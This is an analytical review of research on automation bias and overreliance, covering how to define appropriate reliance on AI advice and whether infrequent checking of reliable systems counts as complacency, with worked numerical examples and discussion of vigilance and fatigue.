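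In two further scenarios, about a car and a nuclear power plant, students again showed no overall preference for the computer, but they did prefer to act. When the power plant's computer recommended an emergency shutdown and the gauges showed nothing wrong, students leaned towards the computer, with an average of 0.36. When the gauges indicated that a shutdown was needed and the computer reported no problem, they leaned towards the gauges by almost the same amount, with an average of -0.38. Some of the commission errors in the flight simulation may therefore have come from a readiness to act that was unrelated to automation.

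Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mainly because they do not look at the other information, and that they weigh it fairly when it is in front of them. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Nobody recorded where participants in the flight simulation looked. The students in the scenarios had no joystick to control and no ten-second limit, and they read the reliability of each source as a percentage. People might weigh a gauge fairly under those conditions and still dismiss it after a quick glance in flight.

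Another of Skitka's experiments makes it less certain that people follow bad advice only because they do not check it. It used the same simulation with 144 students, working alone or in pairs. She told some of them that they must verify every directive, and for half of them the aid added the word "Verify" to each one. Neither measure reliably reduced commission errors, and neither did working in pairs. Explaining the two types of error and how to avoid them did help. Students who received this training followed an average of 2.59 wrong directives out of six, compared with 3.84 after the usual training. The students told to verify may have ignored the order, but some may have checked and followed the aid anyway.

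The scenario studies offer little evidence of a disposition to favour the computer. Closed-minded students leaned towards the computer in the aircraft scenario, students who disliked ambiguity did so in the car scenario, and students who liked order did so in the power plant scenario. Each correlation was weak (about 0.26), and none appeared in more than one study. Each study tested ten or more personality scores, so chance could easily produce results like these.

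Skitka's conclusion also changes what "automation bias" means. She wrote that automated information "does not literally bias how people process other information", and that both omission and commission errors come from a lack of vigilance. Mosier and Skitka had drawn on the psychology of judgement to explain how people choose between sources of evidence. If Skitka is right, in most commission errors the person never makes that choice, because they have only one source in mind. Her explanation is then hard to distinguish from an explanation of complacency.

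To separate shortcuts from errors, researchers need a record of what people do before they decide. Later experiments in simulated process control logged which readings people checked. Researchers have also used response times. *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse* describes an experiment in which 24 people each made 2,400 judgements about whether aircraft would come too close together, sometimes with an aid that was right 90% of the time. The researchers fitted a mathematical model of the decision process to the results.

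*Automated decision aids* applies a model of this type to aids of different reliability. The model assumes that people accumulate evidence until one answer has enough support, so researchers can use response times to infer how a person reached an answer. When the aid was unreliable, people mostly treated its advice as an adviser's opinion while they gathered evidence for themselves. When it was reliable, the advice counted directly as evidence for an answer, and it counted more for people who reported more trust in the aid. This kind of analysis can detect a change in how someone decides even when the advice is correct and the person makes no error.

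## When does relying on a machine become overreliance?

Overreliance means relying on a system too much, so anyone who uses the word needs a standard for the right amount. Researchers have used several standards, and the same behavior can be overreliance under one and sensible under another.

### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

Parasuraman and Riley distinguish misuse, their term for overreliance, from disuse, use and abuse. Use is a person's voluntary switching of automation on or off. Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a task without due regard for how well people will perform alongside the machine. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse, so an operator's overreliance may begin with a designer's or manager's decision.

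Parasuraman and Riley argued that many of the false alarms that lead to disuse occur because designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering the base rate, which is how often the dangerous condition occurs. Suppose a fault occurs on one flight in 1,000, and its alarm always detects it but also sounds on 1% of flights without the fault. A pilot who ignores this alarm is neglecting a system that is correct on 99% of flights, even though about ten of every eleven alarms are false.

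Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, kept the terms misuse and disuse and attributed both partly to poorly calibrated trust. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities (overtrust) may lead to misuse, while trust that falls short of them (distrust) may lead to disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers.

Trust can also be more or less specific. Highly specific trust follows the capability of a particular function, or changes in capability from one moment to the next. The Royal Majesty's officers trusted the GPS as much after its antenna cable came apart as before, which Lee and See would call low temporal specificity.

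Calibration is a good standard for trust, but it doesn't determine how much a person should rely on a system. She can be right to follow it every time without trusting it completely. Suppose an aid is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a person working alone is right in 75. If she knows both figures, her trust is well calibrated. She can expect 90 correct answers if she always follows the aid, but only 88.5 if she tries to match its accuracy by following it in 90 cases chosen at random and deciding the other 10 herself.

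In the lecture slides *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, Wickens plots trust and dependence together on one axis and the system's reliability on the other. He labels the region of excessive trust both "complacency" and "automation bias". But he warns that trust and dependence often correlate only weakly, so a questionnaire about trust is a poor measure of overreliance.

### Average, case and outcome

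The simplest standard compares the aid's average reliability with the person's. If the aid is right more often, she should follow it, and doing so is not overreliance. This standard leaves out anything she can see about the case in front of her.

A more demanding standard is based on how reliable the aid is likely to be on the case at hand, given the cues available at the time. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue for judging reliance by expected performance, so that people should accept a recommendation when they can expect the system to do better than they would, and reject it otherwise. That expectation can draw on details of the case, as when an experienced photographer overrides automatic exposure because the scene is snowy. It can also draw on the recommendation itself, as when someone who knows that an aid almost never raises a false alarm accepts its positive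 findings and examines only the negative ones.

The average and case standards agree when a person has no cue to whether the aid is wrong. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes systematic errors, which have a pattern that a person could detect, from random errors, which don't. If all of an aid's errors are random, the best policy is to follow it always or never, depending on whether the aid or the person is right more often. If some are systematic, a person who recognises the pattern may do better with the aid than either would alone.

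Research on AI advice more often uses a third standard, the outcome. By this standard, people rely appropriately if they accept advice that turns out to be right and reject advice that turns out to be wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) likewise write that to complement an AI system, people must follow its recommendations "if and only if these recommendations are correct".

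Under the outcome standard, anyone who accepts a wrong recommendation has overrelied, whatever they knew and however carefully they chose. The standard is easy for researchers to apply because they need only the correct answers, but nobody has those answers when making the decision. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applications with identical details, for which an aid makes identical predictions. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so a loan officer who accepted both predictions relied appropriately once and overrelied once. They also imagine an aid that is right 99.999% of the time, advising someone who is right 60% of the time. If that person is unsure and accepts one of the aid's rare errors, they have overrelied, though it is hard to see what they should have done instead.

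The outcome standard also misses excessive reliance that happens to end well. A driver who follows satellite navigation without checking the road signs relies on it just as heavily when the route is correct as when it is wrong.

Outcome scores can improve even when people's judgement does not. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Participants accepted more advice but were not measurably better at telling good advice from bad. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If an aid is usually right, people can raise a score like this just by accepting more of its advice.

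In some experiments, using the outcome standard leads to few misjudgements. In Skitka's flight simulation, participants could have recognised every wrong directive by reading the gauges, so following one was a mistake by the case standard too.

### A worked example

The aid that is right in 90 of 100 cases shows how far the standards can differ. If the person always follows it, she gets 90 correct answers, 15 more than she would get alone. If she instead checks each output against other information, she might correct 8 of the aid's 10 errors but wrongly reject 3 correct outputs. She would then get 90 + 8 − 3 = 95 correct answers.

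Suppose instead that she accepts all ten errors without checking. She has not overrelied by the average standard, because the aid is better than she is, but she has overrelied ten times by the outcome standard. Whether she has overrelied by the case standard depends on whether she could have checked and whether checking was worth the effort.

If she had no independent information, or no time to consult it, 90 correct answers was the best she could do, and accepting the errors was not overreliance. If she could have checked, she would have needed 100 checks to gain 5 correct answers, or 20 checks for each. At three minutes a check, each extra correct answer would take an hour, which is worthwhile when diagnosing cancer but not when sorting holiday photographs.

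Good cues reduce the amount of checking needed. Suppose she could recognise 20 cases in which the aid was likely to err, and these included the 8 errors she is able to correct. She could then check only those 20, making no more than four checks for each extra correct answer. Similar reasoning applies to how often someone should look at a reliable gauge. The stakes also matter. If the 8 errors are trivial and the 3 correct outputs she rejects are warnings of serious accidents, checking does harm even when it takes no time or effort.

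If checking was worthwhile, her mistake was not checking any of the outputs, including the 90 that were correct. She would also have missed two of the 10 errors even if she had checked. The number of errors is therefore a poor measure of how much she overrelied on the machine.

Whether reliance is excessive also depends on whose interests count. A clerk who is paid by the case may lose an hour to 20 checks that produce one more correct answer, while the customer gets the benefit. Skipping the checks can make sense for the clerk and still be overreliance from the customer's point of view.

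### Formal definitions

Schemmer and colleagues have people answer a question, receive advice and then give a final answer. They set aside cases in which the advice matches the first answer, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice or on herself. From the remaining cases they calculate two ratios:

RAIR = CAIR / CA

RSR = CSR / IA

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of useful corrections that a person accepts. It equals CAIR/CA, where CA is the number of cases in which she is wrong at first and the advice is right, and CAIR is the number of these in which she adopts the advice. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of misleading advice that she resists. It equals CSR/IA, where IA is the number of cases in which she is right at first and the advice is wrong, and CSR is the number of these in which she keeps her answer. Overreliance here means giving up a right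 answer for wrong advice, so a person who accepts wrong advice that matches her own mistake is not overrelying.

Schemmer and colleagues then define appropriate reliance (AR) by performance (P), where H is the person alone, AI the system alone, and H&AI the person with advice:

AR = 1 if P(H&AI) > max(P(H), P(AI)), and 0 otherwise

By this measure, people rely appropriately only if they do better with the advice than either they or the system would alone. This is a demanding goal for a team, but an odd test of whether a person behaved sensibly. In the worked example, a person who always follows the aid scores 90, the same as the aid alone, so AR is 0 even if the person had no way to check the advice.

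Their experiment shows why the two ratios need to be read together. About 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and half of them also saw which words had influenced the AI system's advice. These explanations raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%, while RSR did not change significantly (71.9% to 69.5%). These figures mean that, without explanations, people switched to the advice in about 30% of cases when it was right and 28% when it was wrong, so they apparently could hardly tell the difference and mostly kept their first answer. Schemmer and colleagues, however, took the high RSR without explanations as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. With explanations, the switching rates were 39% and 31%, which suggests some improvement in telling good advice from bad.

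Schemmer and colleagues also described the low RAIR as severe under-reliance. But they had selected the reviews so that the system was right exactly half the time, and participants alone were right about 55% of the time. By the average standard, participants should therefore have ignored the system.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate how much people follow an aid from how well they choose when to follow it. They define the level of reliance as:

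γ = Pr(a = yᴬᴵ | yᴬᴵ ≠ yᴴ)

Here yᴴ is the person's own answer, yᴬᴵ is the aid's answer and a is the final decision, so γ is the probability that she adopts the aid's answer when it differs from her own. Guo and colleagues compare her actual level, γᵇ, with γʳ, the level of an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the two answers and makes the best use of the available information. She overrelies if γᵇ > γʳ and underrelies if γᵇ < γʳ.

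They then divide the cost of her mistakes into two parts:

Reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)

Discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀)

R is the ideal decision-maker's expected score, and B is the person's. R₀ is the score from always following the aid or from never following it, whichever is higher. Rᵐ is the best score possible for someone who follows the aid as often as this person does. Reliance loss is what she loses by following the aid too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss is what she loses by following it in the wrong cases. Dividing both losses by R − R₀ scales them to the most that combining person and aid could gain.

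To apply this to the worked example, suppose the person and the aid disagree in 31 cases, of which the aid is right in 23 and she is right in 8. They agree in the other 69 cases and are both wrong in 2 of them. Suppose also that 95 is the best score possible with the available cues.

| Policy | Disagreements in which she follows the aid | Errors accepted | Correct out of 100 | RAIR | RSR | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
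|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the aid | 31 of 31 | 10 | 90 | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| Checks well | 20 of 31 | 2 | 95 | 87% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Checks badly | 20 of 31 | 7 | 85 | 65% | 38% | 0 | 2 |

The person who checks badly follows the aid exactly as often as she should, so by Guo and colleagues' definition she does not overrely. She accepts fewer errors than the person who always follows the aid, but she gets five fewer answers right because she rejects eight correct outputs. She needs a better way to recognise when the aid is wrong, and advice to rely less would not help her.

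Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law school admission questions with AI advice. Bansal and colleagues had found that explanations did not improve performance, and suspected that the explanations had led people to overrely on the AI. In the reanalysis, people did follow the advice more than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from following the advice on the wrong questions. The main calculation may overstate that loss, because its ideal decision-maker in effect knows from the data which answer was right on each question. Guo and colleagues report that a more cautious estimate supported the same conclusions.

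Their ideal decision-maker also uses every piece of information without spending any time or effort. Where checking takes a lot of either, a person can exceed γʳ and still behave sensibly. Some researchers who adopt the distinction also keep the outcome standard. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) names both a wrong rate of reliance and poor discrimination as causes of inappropriate reliance, but defines appropriate reliance as following the AI system when it is correct.

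### Is overreliance unintentional?

In *Overreliance on AI*, a review of about 60 papers for Microsoft, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2022) define overreliance as occurring when users "start accepting incorrect AI outputs". This definition judges overreliance by its outcome, although "start" also suggests a change over time.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) describe overreliance on language models as relying on them beyond their warranted capabilities, by accepting incorrect outputs or inappropriately delegating decisions. Delegation here includes choices that can't be checked against a correct answer, such as whether to end a relationship, but "inappropriately" doesn't specify a standard. When they classified incidents from a public database, they instead defined overreliance as relying on AI without adequate verification,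 supervision or critical evaluation, which is closer to the case standard. Someone who checks an output properly and still misses an error has overrelied by the first definition but not the second.

Ibrahim and colleagues state that overreliance is "typically unintentional", citing Passi and Vorvoreanu for the point that people do not mean to offload responsibility. Lee and See similarly wrote that misuse occurs when people "inadvertently" violate critical assumptions. This is true in the sense that hardly anyone means to accept an error, but people often skip checks deliberately. Ibrahim and colleagues list saving time and reducing workload among the influences on reliance, and Wickens notes that people use automation they distrust when they have too much to do or when an employer requires it.

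In Undark's *Are We Offloading Critical Thinking to Chatbots?* (2025), Lev Tankelevitch of Microsoft Research reports that people may review AI outputs less critically when they see a task as low-stakes. Another researcher quoted there, Vecchione, finds it understandable that people on a deadline would do the same. None of these sources measures how often people deliberately skip checks, but together they are reason not to assume that it is rare.

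Overreliance may often be unintentional, but the definition should not require it to be. Someone who skips a check because she correctly judges that it is not worth her time relies on the system about as much as she should, even if an error gets through. If she misjudges, her overreliance can fairly be called unintentional, because she meant to rely on the system but not to rely on it too much. That description does not fit a clerk who knowingly skips checks at a customer's expense, or an employee who obeys an order to use a system that she considers unfit for the job.

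The remedy for overreliance depends on its cause. Someone who overestimates a system needs to know more about its errors, while someone short of time needs quicker ways to check its answers. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu (2024) report that explanations designed for verification, expressions of uncertainty and a system's critiques of its own answers can reduce overreliance by making checking easier, though such measures can also backfire. Fok and Weld give the example of a maze. If an aid indicates only that a route exists, a person has to solve the maze to check the answer, but if it also draws the route, she can trace it in moments.

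People can overrely on an aid for different reasons. The person who follows the aid in all 31 disagreements has a γ of 1 whether she never looked at other information, looked and dismissed it, was busy with another task, or was following her manager's instructions. Ibrahim and colleagues list automation bias and complacency among the mechanisms that researchers have proposed for overreliance. The term "overreliance" does not specify a mechanism, so to explain a case of it, researchers need separate evidence of what people attended to and how they decided.

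## Is it complacent to check a reliable system rarely?

Someone who checks a system only occasionally will eventually miss a failure, but *Attention and Complacency* (2000), by the psychologist Neville Moray and the engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki, argues that such a miss does not prove complacency. A person with several tasks should rarely check a reliable system, so that she can look more often at things that change frequently. Even if she divides her attention well, some failures will happen while she is looking at something else.

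Moray returned to the argument in *Monitoring, Complacency, Scepticism and Eutactic Behaviour* (2003). He argued that to find out whether a person is complacent, researchers must compare how often she looks with how often an ideal observer would look in the same job. He called her complacent if she looks less often than the ideal observer, sceptical if she looks more often, and "eutactic" (from Greek roots meaning well ordered) if she looks about as often.

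These labels describe how a person checks the system, regardless of whether she catches a failure. A eutactic person can miss a failure, and a complacent one can catch it by happening to look at the right moment. Scepticism is also a mistake, because a sceptical person will miss fewer failures than either but do her other tasks less well.

Gemma Innes-Jones, the consultant who wanted accident investigators to drop the word "complacency", described the behaviour in similar terms. In a passage that Aerossurance reproduces, an operator weighs the lower workload of monitoring less against the risk that the automation will fail. The operator makes a mistake only if she misjudges the workload or the risk, and missing a failure is poor evidence that she misjudged either.

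### How often should someone look at a dial?

Moray and Inagaki's ideal observer follows the sampling theorem, a result from communication theory about signals that rise and fall, such as the position of a pointer on a dial. If the highest frequency in the signal is W cycles per second (its bandwidth), an observer who looks at regular intervals needs at least 2W looks per second to reconstruct it. For a pointer that never swings back and forth faster than once every ten seconds, this means a look at least every five seconds. With fewer looks, the observer will miss some swings or mistake fast ones for slow ones.

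John Senders had tested in 1964 whether people look at instruments in this way, and Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, describe what he did. Five undergraduates watched four dials whose pointers moved at random, with bandwidths of 0.08, 0.16, 0.32 and 0.64 cycles per second. They pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a set value. They did this for an hour a day for 30 days while a camera filmed their eyes. The number of looks per second at each dial (GR, for glance rate) rose with its bandwidth in almost a straight line:

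GR = 0.05 + 2.44W

The theorem requires 1.28 looks per second for the fastest dial, and this line gives 1.61. For the slowest, it requires 0.16 and the line gives about 0.25. The students looked somewhat more often than they needed to, but divided their looks among the dials in roughly the right proportions.

Senders's later experiments with six dials gave less neat results. Five high school students, each with at least ten hours of training, watched dials with bandwidths from 0.03 to 0.48, and the line became GR = 0.18 + 0.61W. They looked at the slowest dial about three times as often as the theorem requires, and at the fastest about half as often. The six dials had the same total bandwidth as the original four, so the theorem requires 2.4 looks per second in both cases. The two lines imply that people made about 3.1 with four dials and 1.8 with six. Senders thought that the students may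 have struggled to remember the state of the very slow dials, and so paid less attention to the fast ones.

Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students and a modern eye tracker, and got nearly the same line. The students had no automation to rely on, and each watched only seven 90-second videos, so they had little opportunity to become complacent. They still caught only about half of the crossings, though a catch counted only if they pressed a key within half a second. They caught 31% of the crossings on the slowest dial and about 47% or more on each of the others.

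This supports Moray and Inagaki's main point. Even with no automation to make them complacent, people trying to catch every event still miss many, and they miss the most on the dial that changes least.

However, the result is a problem for the sampling theorem. Students looked at the slowest dial about twice as often as the theorem requires in the layout that needed the least eye movement, and about four times as often in the layout that needed the most, but still missed most crossings. The theorem gives the number of looks needed to reconstruct a pointer's whole movement, which is a different task from noticing a crossing as it happens. For the slowest dial, it requires one look every 17 seconds. Anyone who looked only that often would have had to predict most crossings to catch them.

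### What the sampling theorem leaves out

The theorem requires a known bandwidth, which most failures do not have. The antenna cable on the Royal Majesty worked for years and then separated, and such an abrupt change has no highest frequency. An operator can learn how fast a pointer swings by watching it, but she cannot learn the rate of an event she has never seen.

The theorem also assumes that people look at regular intervals, whatever they saw last time, but Eisma and colleagues found that they do not. The students in their study were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was near the threshold as when it was 45 degrees away, and they looked more at fast-moving pointers. Senders had suspected this in the 1960s but could not record eye movements and pointer positions together. Moray likewise expected that someone who saw a value close to its limit would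 look again sooner. So a long gap between looks may be sensible if the last reading was far from the limit.

The theorem also leaves out how serious it would be to miss a problem, so it prescribes the same number of looks for two dials with the same bandwidth, even if one shows oil pressure and the other cabin temperature. It doesn't account for a pilot's inability to read two instruments at once. In the 1960s Carbonell proposed a model that deals with both problems. The risk attached to each instrument is the severity of the consequences if it passes its limit, multiplied by the probability that it will, which grows with the time since the last look. The best policy is to look next at the instrument with the highest risk.

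Christopher Wickens and his colleagues later developed a model of where people actually look, called SEEV after its four terms: salience, effort, expectancy and value. Its usual published form is:

P(A) = sS − efEF + exEX + vV

P(A) is the probability of looking at a particular area, such as one instrument. S is how much the area stands out from its surroundings, EF is the eye or head movement needed to reach it, EX is how likely something is to change there, and V is how much it matters to notice the change. The lower-case letters are the weights given to each influence. Some versions multiply EX by V instead of adding them, much as Carbonell multiplied probability by cost.

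Salience and effort can make a person look more or less often than is ideal, even when her attitude hasn't changed. When Eisma and colleagues put the fast dials in the middle of the screen, students looked at them far more than at the slow ones, and the slope of the line was 1.00. In the layout that required the most eye movement, with the fastest dials in the corners, the slope was only 0.44. A researcher who compared looks in the two layouts with the sampling theorem might conclude that the second layout had made students complacent about the fast dials, when it had only made those dials harder to look at.

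The small letters that reported the loss of signal on the Royal Majesty had high value, but their low salience and expectancy, and the effort of checking them, made the crew less likely to look at them.

SEEV helps explain why people miss things, but it does not by itself establish how often they should look. That depends on how likely a failure is, how much harm it would do, and how much time and effort it takes to look for one.

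### The best interval between looks

A simple model with made-up numbers shows how these combine. Suppose an operator looks at an automated system every T minutes, and the system fails an average of λ times per minute. Each look causes a loss of c, in effort or neglected work, and each minute of undetected failure causes a loss of k. A look always reveals a failure that has already happened.

Looking costs c/T per minute. A failure can begin at any point between two looks, so it waits T/2 minutes on average before she finds it, at a cost of kT/2. The total cost per minute is therefore:

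c/T + λkT/2

If she looks less often, the first part falls and the second rises. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which gives the best interval:

T = √(2c/λk)

Let c = 1 and k = 10. If the system fails once every 100 minutes on average, she should look every 4.5 minutes. If it fails once every 10,000 minutes, she should look every 45 minutes. The second system is a hundred times as reliable, but she should look only a tenth as often, because the interval between looks grows with the square root of the average time between failures.

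Suppose that an experimenter counts a failure as detected only if the operator finds it within 5 minutes. With the less reliable system, an ideal observer finds every failure in time. With the more reliable one, she does so only if the failure begins in the last 5 of the 45 minutes between looks. Her detection rate drops from 100% to about 11%, although she monitors both systems as well as possible.

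The next table compares her with two other people watching the more reliable system.

| Interval between looks | Moray and Inagaki's label | Total cost per minute | Failures found within 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 minutes | Sceptical | 0.224 | 100% |
| 45 minutes | Eutactic | 0.045 | 11% |
| 3 hours | Complacent | 0.096 | 3% |

The sceptical person detects every failure but has the highest costs, about five times those of the eutactic person. The complacent person's costs are about twice the minimum. If each person meets a single failure, the eutactic one has an 89% chance of missing it and the complacent one a 97% chance, so an investigator who knows only that someone missed a failure can infer almost nothing about which of the two it was.

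In this model, reliability alone does not justify checking a system rarely. The best interval for the more reliable system would again be 4.5 minutes if each undetected minute cost 1,000 instead of 10, or if a look cost a hundredth as much.

A rough calculation for the Royal Majesty illustrates this. It assumes that a GPS fails silently once every three and a half years, which is how long that ship's receiver had a good record, and that comparing it with the Loran-C takes two minutes of an officer's time at a dollar a minute. If the $7 million loss is spread evenly over the 33.5 hours between the break in the cable and the grounding, each minute the failure went undetected cost about $3,500. The best interval between comparisons is then about 46 minutes.

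All of these inputs are guesses, and the harm did not build up evenly, since the ship was in little danger until it came near land. But the square root makes the answer fairly stable. Even if each comparison cost five times as much, the officers should have made one about every hour and three quarters, or nearly 20 on that voyage. The NTSB concluded that they had not been deliberately comparing the two receivers at all, so on these figures Moray and Inagaki's argument cannot excuse them.

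### Did people in the experiments look too little?

The 1993 experiment is harder to judge. Its participants missed far more failures when they also had manual tasks to do, but so would an ideal observer. With nothing else to do, she should check the automated system nearly all the time. When she has other tasks, each check takes time away from them, so she should check less often. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, but this is also when a missed failure is the weakest evidence of complacency.

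The comparison between constant and varying automation is better evidence. The much higher detection rate with varying automation shows that the constant group could have looked more, but not that they should have. They may have looked too little, or the people with varying automation may have looked too much and been sceptical in Moray and Inagaki's sense. To decide between these possibilities, researchers would need to know how often each group looked and what they gave up by looking.

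In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) modelled the best way to divide looks among several tasks in a flight simulation, one of them automated, and assigned a penalty to any other division. They then applied the model to previously reported experimental results.

In their model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. This is surprising, because the interval formula gives a tenfold difference between the two systems in the example. One possible reason is that simulations of this kind often set a deadline. Skitka's participants, for instance, had ten seconds to respond to a gauge. Once a deadline has passed, it makes no difference how soon someone looks.

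The effect of a deadline is easy to work out. Suppose that a failure does no harm if the operator finds it within D minutes and costs M if she does not. Looking every D minutes is enough to catch every failure. At any longer interval T, she catches a share D/T of them, and her total cost per minute is:

c/T + λM(1 − D/T)

This equals λM + (c − λMD)/T, so the cost either rises steadily or falls steadily as T gets longer. The best choice is therefore either to look every D minutes, if λMD is greater than c, or not to look at all, if it is less. With c = 1, D = 5 and M = 5,000, she should look at both systems in the example every 5 minutes, although one is a hundred times as reliable as the other. With M = 1,000, she should still look at the less reliable system every 5 minutes, but not at the more reliable one at all.

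The person who caught one failure in nine was therefore an ideal observer only because the example assumed that harm builds up gradually. If missing the 5-minute deadline carried a penalty of 5,000, she would be checking far too rarely. Participants in an experiment have to guess which situation they are in unless someone tells them how much a missed failure counts compared with poor steering. They may behave sensibly given their guess and still fall short of the experimenter's standard.

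Bagheri and Jamieson also found that participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it in a more "expensive" way. This counts against the defence that such people already divide their attention as well as they can. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, which Bagheri and Jamieson considered inconsistent with blaming complacency for the participants' poor overall performance.

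Whether they were right depends on what complacency means. If it is a state that develops as people get used to a machine that works, monitoring should get worse with experience, and an improvement is evidence against it. Thackray and Touchstone's experiment was evidence against the idea for a similar reason. But if complacency means only monitoring less than a standard requires, someone can be complacent for a whole session while steadily improving. A high cost does not show that someone monitored too little either, because unnecessary looks can also raise it. The improvement suggests that participants were still learning how to share their attention among the tasks, which is fairly natural for people new to a simulation and less blameworthy than complacency.

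### Is complete checking the best checking?

Researchers who defend the concept of complacency reply with evidence that does not depend on counting misses. In experiments on simulated process control, Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues identified the readings a person needs to confirm an aid's diagnosis of a fault, then recorded which of them participants looked up. Many participants did not look up all of them.

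This measure is an improvement because it separates checking from errors, which addresses the complaint about relabelling. The list of necessary readings is also based on how the process works rather than on hindsight about a particular mistake.

However, "necessary" here means necessary for being sure that the diagnosis is correct, and being sure may not be worth the effort. Suppose, again only for illustration, that an aid's diagnosis is wrong one time in 20, that acting on a wrong diagnosis is 100 times as bad as having to look up one reading, and that confirming a diagnosis completely takes five readings. A sensible person starts with the reading that exposes the most errors, and each further reading exposes fewer new ones.

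| Reading | Share of wrong diagnoses it newly exposes | Expected saving if an error costs 100 | Expected saving if an error costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 3.00 | 30.0 |
| 2 | 25% | 1.25 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 8% | 0.40 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 3% | 0.15 | 1.5 |

If an error costs 100, only the first two readings save more than they cost to look up. A person who looks up just those two spends 2 to save 4.25, while someone who looks up all five spends 5 to save 5 and does no better than someone who never checks. If the benchmark is complete checking, the first person seems complacent because she made only two of the five required checks, even though her policy is the best one. If an error costs 1,000, every reading is worth looking up, so checking all five is the best policy.

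Skipping some of the full set of readings is therefore evidence of complacency only when the last reading is worth the time it takes. This is often true in a chemical plant or on a flight deck, where errors can have serious consequences and a reading takes seconds. It is much less obvious in a laboratory, where a wrong diagnosis harms nobody. An experimenter can avoid part of the problem by instructing participants to verify every diagnosis in full. Anyone who then skips a reading has broken a rule, and many workplaces use that standard. But the experiment then shows that people do not always follow the rule, without establishing whether the rule requires a sensible amount of checking.

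The verification experiments partly answer Moray and Inagaki's critique by providing the standard they demanded, one that is separate from missed failures. The experiments show that people often check less than complete verification would require, but not that people check less than they should given the time and effort involved. Bagheri and Jamieson came closer to testing this because they took the burden of monitoring into account, but their results don't clearly support either side.

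One weakness of the critique is that a defender of the operator can always find her eutactic by choosing the penalties for looking and for undetected failure afterwards, because almost any interval between looks is ideal for some combination of the two. In the interval example, looking every three hours would be the best policy if a single look carried the same penalty as 1.6 minutes of undetected failure, instead of a tenth of a minute. To test whether people monitor well, researchers have to fix the penalties in advance and tell participants what they are. They could then vary them. If the penalty for each undetected minute rises fourfold, an ideal observer should halve the interval between her looks. A defender could not use the sampling argument to excuse someone who kept looking as rarely as before.

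## Is complacency the same as tiredness or fading vigilance?

A person can monitor a system too little for reasons unrelated to how much she relies on it. She may have been on watch for hours, slept badly, or let her mind wander. Any of these can make her miss a failure, and an investigator might call any of them complacency. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) cites an analysis of NASA incident reports in which 77% of the incidents with suspected overreliance on automation also involved a probable failure of vigilance. However, the analysts inferred both from the same written accounts, so the overlap may partly reflect how hard it is to tell them apart afterwards.

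### Why people stop noticing

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study why radar operators missed targets. In his clock test, published in 1948, people watched a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps for two hours and reported the rare occasions when it jumped twice as far. Their detection rate fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Psychologists call this decline over time in the detection of rare signals the vigilance decrement. It does not require automation, since the participants in the clock test had none to rely on.

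One explanation for fading vigilance is that watching for rare signals takes effort and uses up mental resources faster than they recover. *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* (Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher, 2017) cites several studies in which participants rated vigilance tasks as mentally demanding. The other explanation, under-stimulation, is that too little happens to keep a person alert, so she puts in less effort or her attention drifts. In one version, a person's capacity for attention temporarily shrinks to fit an easy task.

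Mackworth's remedies do not show whether performance fell because resources ran low or because the task was under-stimulating. Breaks and shorter watches improved performance, as expected if resources need time to recover, but a break also relieves boredom. Amphetamines and a telephone call in the middle of the watch helped for a while. Under-stimulation explains those results more easily, although a stimulant might also help someone whose resources were running low.

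In *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously* (2026), Sharpe, Horne and Blacker argue that biology may limit sustained attention in ways that training and motivation cannot reliably overcome. They cite a review of occupational research that found performance declined within 5 to 15 minutes in military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic control and lifeguarding work. They interpret the large effects in that review as showing that time on task explains most of the variation in performance. This probably overstates the importance of time on task, because the statistic they quote, partial eta squared, normally leaves out stable differences between people when researchers test the same people repeatedly. They accept that experienced operators can sometimes compensate and that the evidence does not establish a fixed limit.

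### Fatigue and mind wandering

Fatigue is a reduced capacity or willingness to keep working, brought on by long effort or lack of sleep. It differs from the vigilance decrement, which can appear within half an hour even in a well-rested person. Someone who has been awake all night is already tired when her watch begins. Some researchers distinguish active fatigue, which comes from sustained high demands, from passive fatigue, which comes from long supervision with little to do. Automation can therefore tire a person without making her complacent.

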